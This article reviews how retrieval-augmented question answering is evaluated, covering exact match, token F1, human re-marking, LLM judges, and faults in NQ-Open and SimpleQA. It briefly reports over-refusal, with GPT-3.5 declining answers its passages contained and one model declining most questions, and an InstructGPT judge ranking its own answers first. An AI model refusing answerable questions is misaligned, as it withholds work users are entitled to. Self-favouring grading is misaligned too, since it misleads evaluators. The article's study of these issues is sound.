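# The limits of current evaluation of retrieval-augmented question answering with large language models

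## How retrieval-augmented question answering works and how answers are traditionally scored

Open-domain question answering (ODQA) is the task of answering questions on any subject from a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia or the web, without being given a relevant passage. It took shape around 1999 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For two decades the expected output was a name, a date or a short phrase, and the standard benchmarks still compare such a phrase with a short list of accepted answers. Large language models now reply in paragraphs of cited prose. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), they write these paragraphs from documents that a search step retrieves for the question. Most disputes about evaluating RAG start from the mismatch between this prose and the short answers in the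 benchmarks.

### From a question to a cited answer

*Ragnarök* (Pradeep, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is a software framework that supplied baseline systems for TREC's first RAG track. The paper shows what the system retrieved and wrote in response to the question "how often should you take your toddler to the potty when potty training?"

Before any questions arrived, the team split about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million overlapping passages by sliding a ten-sentence window along each document, five sentences at a time. For each question, BM25 quickly finds 100 candidate passages. BM25 is a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. A reranker, here a language model trained to put a list of passages in order, then sorts the candidates, and the best 20 are kept. The reranker is too slow to run on millions of passages but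 can handle 100.

The prompt is plain text that begins with an instruction to answer from the context and to say when the context does not contain the answer. The question comes next, followed by the numbered passages with their titles and a request for a complete answer that cites each supporting passage.

For the toddler question, the published example used the ten best passages and two models from 2024. Cohere's Command R+ wrote four sentences, each with at least one citation. The first was that there is no magic number of trips, and one of its citations leads to a parenting article that contains those words. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote seven sentences, which were more detailed. Four of them have no citation, including the advice to plan a trip every 90 to 120 minutes, so a parent has no cited source for checking that figure.

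Systems of 2026 keep this basic structure and add steps. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into as many as seven search queries, some of which are made-up passages resembling what a good source might contain. The system retrieves 200 documents for each query from a collection of 553 million. It merges the lists by giving a document 1/(60 + rank) for each list on which it appears and adding up these scores. A document ranked third on two lists scores 2/63, or 0.032, and places above a document ranked first on only one list, which scores 1/61, or 0.016. Language models then grade and reorder the merged documents.

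The same system builds its answer by extracting single claims from the evidence, linking each to its source documents, and turning each into a sentence of 12 to 28 words. Another model then compares each sentence with every document cited in it and labels the pair as support, partial support or no support. If the label is no support, the system deletes the citation but keeps the sentence. As a result, 1,948 of its 8,003 answer units had no citation. The answers averaged 996 words.

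### Copying a span, or answering from memory

Two other designs shaped the benchmarks, and neither produces text of this kind. One is the extractive reader, which copies its answer from a passage. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, which first fetches five Wikipedia articles out of about five million. Its reader gives each word one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, then returns the span of at most 16 words with the highest product of start and end probabilities. An extractive reader can answer correctly only if the retrieved text contains the answer. On one set of questions, the five articles contained the answer for 77.8%, so DrQA's accuracy could not exceed that figure.

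A closed-book model answers questions without consulting documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained T5, a Google language model with up to 11 billion parameters, on questions and answers alone. They compared the model to a student in a closed-book exam, who has to rely on what they memorised. Readers have no source to check, and the model produces realistic-looking answers when it lacks the fact.

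RAG combines search with a model that writes in its own words. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name. Its system processed each passage separately instead of putting them all into one prompt. In one version, it scored a candidate answer by multiplying the probability that search assigned to each retrieved document by the probability of the answer given that document, then adding up the products. On the benchmark described below, the system got 44.5% of questions right, against 41.5% for an extractive reader and 36.6% for the best closed-book model.

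Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer, where an extractive reader would score zero. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and some from the model's parameters, and the score does not distinguish between them. The same uncertainty applies to any sentence a RAG system writes today.

### Natural Questions-Open

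The benchmark behind those percentages, *Natural Questions*, began as a reading test. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues collected real queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. About 50 annotators read the pages, spending an average of 80 seconds per question, and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer inside it if there was one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Only 36% of the questions received a short answer or a yes-or-no answer. The team also reported that real questions often have several acceptable answers, and that it is often debatable whether a given answer is acceptable.

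Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, turned Natural Questions into an open-domain test. They kept the questions with short answers, dropped every answer longer than five tokens (a token here is roughly a word), and removed the Wikipedia page paired with each question. The resulting benchmark, Natural Questions-Open (NQ-Open), has 79,168 training questions and 3,610 test questions. Each question comes with gold answers, the strings that the benchmark lists in advance as correct. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports an average of 1.2 gold answers per question, against 13.7 for TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions.

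The conversion made the test easy to run with any search method over any collection. It also removed every question whose answer is an explanation and, for the remaining questions, the page that showed why the answer was right.

### Exact match and token F1

The scoring rules come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset older than NQ-Open in which a system has to pick the words in a given paragraph that answer a question. The team said they chose this format partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free text. Comparing strings makes sense there because the right answer appears word for word in the paragraph. Open-domain researchers removed the paragraph but kept the rules. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) surveyed 52 datasets and found that exact match and F1 were the most common metrics for short answers.

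Both begin with normalisation, which removes differences that should not matter. The script in Hugging Face's *compute score* puts the text in lower case, then deletes punctuation, then the articles "a", "an" and "the", and finally surplus spaces. Exact match is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to any normalised gold answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both strings as bags of tokens, ignores their order, and counts the tokens they share:

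precision = shared tokens / tokens in the system's answer

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a question has several gold answers, the system's F1 is the highest it gets against any one of them. The benchmark score for either metric is the average over all questions.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a system answering in a full sentence. The gold answer is "1995" and the system writes "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". The strings differ, so exact match is 0. Normalisation removes "the" and leaves seven tokens, one of which is in the gold answer. Precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is (2/7)/(8/7) = 0.25.

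The sentence is correct but loses points for its length. If the gold answer were "Kate Mulgrew" and the system wrote "Kate Winslet", the shared first name would give the wrong answer an F1 of 0.5, twice the score of the correct sentence. A 996-word answer that contains the gold answer "1995" once would score about 0.002.

Researchers have modified the procedure in different ways. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced Meta's model of that name, describes cutting the generated text at the first line break, final dot or comma before scoring it. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer to an NQ question as correct if it contains the gold string. That rule would accept the Jordan sentence, but it would also accept "Jordan did not return in 1995". The paper calls this measure "string exact match", so scores reported under nearly the same name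 may not be comparable.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) still uses SQuAD's original normalisation rule for its exact-match score. Because the rule removes articles, the answer "A" for a blood type becomes an empty string, and *SAGE-QA* has to avoid counting it as a refusal to answer. Hand checks since 2020 have found that exact match marked many correct answers wrong.

### Two statistics for agreement

Researchers test a scoring method by comparing its results with those of another method, usually human judgement. They mostly use two statistics for this.

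Kendall's tau compares rankings. Suppose two methods each rank the same systems, or in TREC's vocabulary the same runs, a run being the full set of outputs that one system submits. Go through every pair of systems and count the pairs that both methods put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite order (D). Then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

If there are no ties, C + D is the total number of pairs, and the share of pairs ranked in opposite order is D/(C + D) = (1 − tau)/2. Four systems make six pairs. If the two rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the share is (1 − 0.67)/2, or about one pair in six.

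Any reported tau is worth converting into the share of pairs on which the two methods disagree. A tau of 0.89 means they disagree on about 5% of pairs, and 0.51 means about 24%. Two unrelated rankings would have a tau of 0 on average, with half of the pairs reversed. Tau ignores the size of the gaps between systems' scores, so swapping two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as swapping two that are far apart.

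Kappa compares individual verdicts. Two judges who mark answers as correct or incorrect will sometimes agree by luck, and kappa discounts that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judges use each label. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, which is 86.4% agreement, and the reported kappa was 0.728. Chance agreement was therefore about 50%, as expected if the annotators used both labels about equally often.

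In an invented set of 100 answers, nearly all of them good, each judge marks 90 as correct and 10 as incorrect. They agree on 83 correct answers but only 3 incorrect ones. Observed agreement is 86%, almost the same as before, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.04/0.18 = 0.22.

Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded scales, giving partial credit when two grades are close but not identical. When Irankhah and colleagues had several models grade the same documents for relevance, the models gave identical grades in 38% to 57% of cases, but weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74.

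### Correctness, support and faithfulness

An answer with citations can fail in more ways than a bare answer string can. An answer is correct if what it says is true. A citation supports a statement if the cited source backs it up. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the track tested support by comparing each sentence with the document it cited. An answer is faithful if it says only what the retrieved passages say, whether or not they are true.

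Lee and colleagues used a question that shows how these differ: "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?" The gold answer is seven. Suppose search returns two passages. One is a Wikipedia sentence from their paper about Alabama being one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. The other is an outdated almanac page, invented for this example, that lists eight congressional districts for Alabama.

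| Answer | Source cited | Correct | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama has seven congressional districts. | Food tax | Yes | No | No |
| Alabama has eight congressional districts. | Food tax | No | No | Yes |
| Alabama has eight congressional districts. Each elects two members. | Almanac, for the first sentence only | No | Yes | No |

The answer "seven" is true, but neither passage gives the number of districts, so it must have come from the model's parameters or from a misreading of the food-tax sentence. A check that only looked for the string "seven" in the cited passage would accept it. The bare answer "eight" repeats the almanac accurately but cites the wrong passage. The two-sentence answer cites the almanac correctly but adds a claim that neither passage contains.

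That last answer counts as supported only if the grader looks at its citations. Under the 2026 TREC rules that Irankhah and colleagues followed, an uncited sentence scores zero for citation recall, which would halve its mark.

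## Why exact-match benchmarks misjudge language-model answers

### Marking the same answers by hand

The most direct test of exact match is to have people judge answers it has already scored. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, which the organisers ran on eight entries to a 2020 competition that set disk-space limits for open-domain systems. The questions were new but of the same kind as those in Natural Questions. Three raters labelled each answer as definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect, and at least two had to agree on a label. One Facebook system scored 53.9% under exact match, 67.4% when only definitely correct answers counted, and 79.9% when possibly correct answers counted too. Human judgement also reversed some close rankings. Microsoft's entry went from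 0.1 points ahead of the Facebook system to 1.6 points behind, and the runner-up overtook the winner among systems under 500 MiB.

Those entries still gave short answers. In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues ran a similar test that included InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, which tends to answer in sentences. They drew 301 random questions from NQ-Open and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. The other two were InstructGPT answering from memory, once with only the question in its prompt (zero-shot) and once with 64 sample questions and answers from NQ-Open's training data before the question (few-shot).

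The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two annotators, who could use a search engine, marked each answer without knowing which system had written it or whether it was the gold answer. A third annotator settled disagreements. The team also tried two automatic graders. One was an equivalence model, a small classifier trained to decide whether two answers to a question mean the same. The other was an LLM judge, InstructGPT itself. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method marked correct for five of the systems.

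| System | Retrieval | Exact match | Equivalence model | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | No | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | No | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR (copies a span) | Yes | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD (writes its answer) | Yes | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² (writes its answer) | Yes | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

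Every system scored higher when people judged its answers than under exact match, by 24 points on average. The gain was smallest for DPR, which copies its answers out of Wikipedia, and largest for zero-shot InstructGPT, which went from last place to within two points of the best retrieval systems. Few-shot InstructGPT rose from second-to-last place to first. The 64 examples in its prompt nearly tripled InstructGPT's exact-match score but added only 4.4 points to its score from human annotators, so the examples mostly changed the form of the answers.

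Tau between the exact-match ranking and the human ranking was 0.23, compared with 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for the equivalence model and 0.75 for the LLM judge. In the published scores, exact match put 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the annotators, and 17 of those 24 pairs include one of the InstructGPT systems. For the ten retrieval systems alone, tau for exact match is about 0.66. Exact match ranked systems passably when they all answered in the benchmark's style, but it failed once the comparison included a system with a different style.

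### The correct answers that exact match rejected

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) expressed a gold answer in different words. For example, the system wrote "B. R. Ambedkar" where the benchmark had "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", and "ordinary citizens" where it had "citizens". Another 10.1% were full sentences containing the gold answer, like the one about Michael Jordan's return to the NBA. Punctuation could also cause a mismatch, because normalisation turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not match "s block".

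Another 20.6% were answers to questions that call for a list or have many good answers. Asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, a system named the Postal Service, which was missing from the gold answers. In 15% of cases, the system's answer and the gold answer differed in level of detail. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both correct answers to when the 50th star was added to the American flag, and "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both correct answers to where the Citrus Bowl takes place.

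The remaining large group, 14%, came from ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers in the benchmark itself. The question "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" has a different answer every week. The gold answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", when it should have been "Mestizos".

This last group matters because better grading does little for it. The LLM judge still rejected 149 of the 493 answers, and the equivalence model rejected 217. Nearly all the answers they accepted differed from the gold answer in wording, number format or level of detail. Both graders did about as badly as exact match when the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong, because they too compare answers with the gold answer. They also struggled with list questions, though this now looks fixable. *ListQA* (2026) has an LLM judge mark lists element by element, and the judge agreed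 with people on 92.8% of 3,313 elements (kappa 0.79).

### Ambiguous, dated and mislabelled questions

The number of faulty benchmark questions depends on what counts as a fault. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) looked for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions and concluded that over half of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous. Srivastava and Memon cite the clear case of "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", since Charles X abdicated that year and Louis-Philippe took the throne.

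Other cases are matters of opinion. The EfficientQA raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. All three found "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could mean a player, a team or anyone including coaches, but each judged the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers" differently. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) applies a stricter definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if its answers conflict. The location of the oldest bristlecone pine can be given as a peak, a state or a country without conflict, because all three contain the same tree. Applying this definition moved 206 AmbigQA questions from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way.

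Ambiguous questions seem to lower systems' scores without changing their ranking much. When the EfficientQA organisers kept only the 51.5% of questions that passed a strict clarity test, the share of definitely correct answers rose to around 80% for the best three systems, and the order of the eight systems barely changed.

Gold answers also go out of date. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) reports that in one re-annotated subset of NQ-Open, 48% of the answers changed between 2018 and 2021. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, about 10% of their 7,830 from Natural Questions, and then looked up current answers on the web. By July 2025, 24% of the gold answers to those questions no longer matched the current ones.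 This means roughly 2.5% of all the questions had outdated answers, which may be an overestimate because the automatic lookup was right in only about 90% of the cases that the team checked by hand.

The 2.5% error mainly affects systems that are up to date. On questions whose answers change over time, the eight models in the study lost the point for giving a current answer in 10% to 24% of cases. This should happen more often to a system that searches the live web than to a model answering from old training data.

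Some gold answers were wrong from the start. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, found one that was just an opening bracket, for a question about the season of *Gossip Girl* in which a character dies. They dropped 590 of the 3,610 NQ-Open test questions (16%) because the answer changes over time or the gold answer was badly broken, but only 3% of their TriviaQA sample. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, sampled 200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets and discarded 39 because the gold answer was wrong.

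### Wrong answers that graders accepted

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, because the answer would have to be identical to a gold one, but the automatic graders of 2023 often did. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, annotators marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers as wrong. The team found that 47 of these, mostly long answers with extra detail, contained statements that could not be traced to any source. The LLM judge accepted 30 of the 47, and the equivalence model accepted 18. In a later run with GPT-4 as the judge, it accepted 9.

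InstructGPT, used as the judge, ranked its own zero-shot answers first among the 12 systems, at 77.1%, while people ranked them below its few-shot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the zero-shot and few-shot versions tied at 68.8%, and agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) rose to 0.79.

In one published example, InstructGPT was asked "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?" and named Jack Nicholson, with supporting details. The annotators marked the answer wrong because he won in 1976, but the award was for a film released in 1975, so even this verdict depends on how the question is read. An example from Wang and colleagues is clearer. Asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, the system named Bidhan Chandra Roy, and GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, accepted this although the gold answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

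### A repeat with answer patterns

TREC's older question-answering tests allowed for variation in wording by using regular expressions as gold answers, so a single pattern could accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on 444 questions from the 2002 test and had annotators judge the 1,872 distinct answers in the same way as before. The retrieval systems searched the original collection of about a million news articles from the late 1990s, while InstructGPT again answered from memory.

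Pattern matching did much better than exact match did on NQ-Open. It underrated the systems by 9.9 points on average and ranked them in the same order as human judges did, except that it swapped the two InstructGPT versions. Annotators also agreed more often than on NQ-Open, with a kappa of 0.835 compared with 0.728. The patterns may not explain all of the improvement, since the people who prepared this dataset had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

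The 2002 results are another reason to distrust the automatic methods. The best system in that year's evaluation, a heavily engineered program, scored 88.1% under pattern matching, higher than all seven modern systems. Annotators scored both InstructGPT versions above it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points, but the equivalence model and the LLM judge still ranked the old program above them.

### How far the result carries

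Kamalloo and colleagues acknowledged two limits in their study. They annotated the answers themselves, and they judged a long answer only on the part that contained the answer to the question. A third limit is that the language models had no search, so the study did not test the kind of system people now use, which writes prose from retrieved documents.

Wang and colleagues filled part of that last gap in the same year. Their dataset, EVOUNA, holds human verdicts on answers from five systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search-backed chatbot. With faulty questions removed, it covers 3,020 questions from NQ-Open and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They used exact match only for the one system that writes short answers. For the language models, they used a looser rule that accepts any answer containing a gold string.

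| System | NQ-Open, string match | NQ-Open, people | TriviaQA, string match | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD (short answers) | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

Under the looser rule, the gap on NQ-Open shrinks to between 10 and 17 points. These figures only weakly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that string matching ranks the systems differently from people, since one pair out of ten changes places on NQ-Open and none does on TriviaQA. Differences of a point or two between systems mean little, because a second table in the paper gives somewhat different human scores for the same systems, and one annotator judged all of Bing Chat's answers while another judged all of GPT-4's. The size of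 the underestimate is better supported. Across the NQ-Open answers, string matching rejected 14.7% that people accepted and accepted only 1.1% that people rejected. One cause was the order of words in dates, since an answer containing "September 8, 2010" does not contain the string "8 September 2010".

GPT-3.5 did worst as a judge on answers from Bing Chat, which uses search. It agreed with people on 93.6% of the short answers to NQ-Open questions but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's, and it ranked Bing Chat last, although people had ranked it first or second.

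*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared exact match with the judgments of four graduate students on 1,200 answers from four language models, all given retrieved passages. Even with retrieval, exact match was poorly suited to answers written in prose. It credited 22% of the 961 answers the students judged correct and one of the 239 they judged incorrect. On NQ-Open, it gave GPT-3.5 a score of 1.4% and FiD, a smaller system trained for the benchmark, 46.6%. GPT-3.5 was ahead, 58.0% to 54.5%, when answers were scored by the share of gold-answer tokens they contained.

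The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues extends the result to newer models that read a supplied passage. Across eight models, the correlation between automatic and human verdicts on single answers averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for exact match was undefined for Llama 3.1 70B because none of its sampled answers was identical to a gold answer. It often wrote "93.5%" where the dataset had "93.5".

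Two studies report more favorable results for automatic metrics, but both fit the pattern. *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, reports that most automatic metrics ranked whole systems almost exactly as people did. On single answers, however, even LLM judges reached correlations with human judgments of only about 0.6 to 0.8. In *ReCoQA* (2026), which asks for precise values from property data, exact match and an LLM judge gave each of four models scores within 0.3 points of each other. *ReCoQA* favors exact match because the judge rejected correct lists whose items were in a different order and accepted a list where the question asked "how many". String comparison works when the answer has one right form and every system has learned to use it. Neither condition holds when a chatbot answers NQ-Open questions, yet string matching on that benchmark remains common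 practice in 2026, according to *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

### What a short gold answer cannot register

Human re-marking corrects the verdict on the short answer in a response but does not cover the rest of the response, because the studies above either told their annotators to ignore it or judged it separately.

The first problem is that exact match doesn't penalize false statements added to a correct answer. The instructions for EVOUNA were to judge the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it, and the 2026 decoding study cuts each response to its first sentence before matching. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, hired students checked whole responses against a passage known to contain the answer. Of 544 responses, 9% were only partly supported by the passage and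 5.7% not at all. When asked where the band One Direction is from, GPT-3.5 gave the gold answer, "London, England", and added the Irish town of Mullingar, which was true but absent from the passage. If it had added a town with no connection to the band, its score against the gold answer would have been no lower.

Exact match also fails to detect missing content, and sometimes rewards leaving it out. Some NQ-Open questions ask for a list, but the dataset stores each item as a separate gold answer. For a question about the states of the north-eastern United States, the stored answers are single names such as "Vermont" and "Maine". A system that writes only "Vermont" therefore gets full marks under exact match, while one that lists all the states gets zero.

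The comparison with the reference answer leaves out citations. Wang and colleagues removed them from Bing Chat's answers before grading, along with the follow-up questions at the end. When asked how long Venus takes to orbit the sun, the chatbot answered 224.7 Earth days and listed six web pages. The grader received only one sentence with the number, so the score did not depend on whether those pages gave that figure.

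The exact-match score also does not depend on whether the system used its documents. On NQ-Open, human markers scored GPT-4 answering from memory and Bing Chat using search 1.1 points apart, and exact match checks both systems' responses against the same gold answers. The difference between the systems matters to readers because only Bing Chat gives them pages to check. Even so, a correct answer from Bing Chat may have come from the model's memory, as with the 2020 RAG system.

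Exact match gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a system's score. The 2023 study of instruction-following models tested abstention by telling models to answer "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. On NQ-Open questions, GPT-3.5 declined 98.4% of the time when given an irrelevant passage, but it also declined 47.4% of the time when the passage contained the answer. Alpaca, a smaller model, never declined in either case.

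## The case for reference answers with better grading

One response to these failures is to keep the gold answers and replace the string comparison. Supporters think exact match fails only at judging whether an answer in different words means the same as the gold answer, and that software can now do this nearly as well as a person. They want to keep the rest of the method because it is objective and easy to reuse. Once someone has done the hard work of writing a question and looking up its answer, anyone can grade any system on it in seconds, and two people who dispute a score can check the fact.

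Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) limited the test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to short questions with a single answer, because a long response can contain dozens of claims. They accepted this limitation and left open whether a model that does well on such questions also writes accurate long answers.

### Comparing answers with a trained classifier

The first fix was a small model trained to compare two answers. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) began by defining when an answer can replace the gold answer: it must leave out nothing relevant to the question and add nothing misleading or excessive. For a question about the acquired condition that causes immunodeficiency, "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can replace the gold answer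 "HIV/AIDS", but the reverse would lose information. Equivalence also depends on how the question is worded. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring. Token F1 doesn't account for the question, which answer is replacing the other, or whether the missing or added words matter.

A team at Google collected 23,260 human ratings of systems' answers to SQuAD questions. Raters judged 55% of the answers that did not exactly match the gold answer to be equivalent to it, and two raters judging the same answer agreed 92% of the time. The team then trained BERT, a small language model, on 9,090 of the rated examples. The classifier, called BEM (for "BERT matching"), takes the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and estimates whether the two answers are equivalent. On new examples it agreed with the raters 89.7%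 of the time, compared with 76.0% for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 54.7% for exact match.

BEM was trained on answers that systems had copied from a passage, and it works best on short answers of that sort. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about pictures, BEM was stricter than an expert judge in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%. On 300 NQ-Open answers that were not exact matches, Bulian and colleagues agreed with BEM 87% of the time. They warned that it generally accepts an answer with an added middle name or a more precise date, even if no source supports the detail. When Kamalloo and colleagues used BEM as their equivalence model, it accepted many of InstructGPT's long wrong answers.

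### Asking a language model to grade

An LLM judge needs no rated examples, and its users can change the rules by editing the prompt. With a gold answer in the prompt, the judge only has to compare two answers, which is easier than checking a fact from scratch. The grader that Wei and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, SimpleQA, is a ChatGPT model with a prompt of about 960 words, most of them examples. In condensed form, it amounts to this:

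> You will receive a question, its gold target and a predicted answer. Choose one grade for the predicted answer.
>
> A (correct): the answer has everything important in the gold target and contradicts none of it. Ignore capitals, grammar, word order and small misspellings of names.
>
> B (incorrect): something in the answer conflicts with the gold target, even if the answer expresses doubt about it.
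>
> C (not attempted): some or all of the gold target is missing, and nothing conflicts with it.
>
> A number must match the gold target to its last significant figure. The answer may omit details that the question already implies.
>
> Reply with one letter.

The full prompt illustrates the grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that gives "Malia and Sasha" but then admits doubt is graded correct. An answer that names Malia and admits not knowing the other name is graded not attempted.

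Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two, though they said this was not a formal study. The grader did worse in another of their checks, in which a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the grader's rejections. If a grader keeps wrongly rejecting 1% or 2% of good answers, that share should grow as systems improve and real errors become rarer.

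More recent tests on harder answers, such as the lists in ListQA and the local-knowledge questions in CUS-QA, found less agreement. Errors in a few percent of verdicts matter little when two systems are ten points apart, but they can change which one ranks higher when the gap is one point.

To find answers that are hard to grade, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded each response ten times with the grading model's randomness turned up and read the ones whose grades varied most. Some were correct answers with extra information, some were refusals mixed with partial explanations, and some were numbers that were nearly right. When asked how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify, for example, a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, while the gold answer was 200.

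The team wrote an acceptable range into the gold answer for numerical questions. For example, the answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 changed from 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365. This step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, an increase larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the finished benchmark. Ranges can be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but the grader now accepts any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

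Haas and colleagues also changed the rule for answers that list several possibilities without settling on one. The original prompt counted them as incorrect, and the new one counts them as not attempted. Under both prompts, the grader ignores extra statements that do not contradict the gold answer, so adding a false one to a correct answer still does not lower the score.

### SimpleQA and its verified revision

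SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Paid annotators wrote questions with one answer that would not change over time. For example, they had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". They could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed or if the sources did not come from at least two websites. After a test with a third annotator, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

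Haas and colleagues found further problems, including 119 questions that ask when municipalities in Colombia were founded. Their revision, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled another question, which left 2,664. They then dropped those sourced from websites that restrict AI crawlers, and balanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218. They checked these against several sources and discarded 145 (12%) as ambiguous or in conflict with other evidence.

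That is four times Wei and colleagues' estimate, and the selection method may explain part of the difference. At several steps, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. These are likely to include questions with wrong gold answers, because even a model that knows the fact is marked wrong on them. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty this way will tend to accumulate wrong gold answers.

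Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so the team finished by cutting the 73 easiest questions. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original benchmark. Scores therefore depend partly on how hard the makers chose to make the test, and comparisons between models are more meaningful than absolute scores. In September 2025, without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and Claude Opus 4 19.2%. Opus 4 declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

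### BrowseComp, for answers that take long searches

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, keeps answers short but makes them hard to find. Its annotators started from a fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that OpenAI's models of the time failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder. One of the 1,266 questions asks for a learning institution, with clues that include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

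Grading an answer takes seconds, but finding it is expensive. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) introduced a 120-question subset because academic groups could not easily afford the full test. An annotator who works backwards from a chosen fact to a question also knows that the fact meets every condition in the question but cannot be sure that nothing else does.

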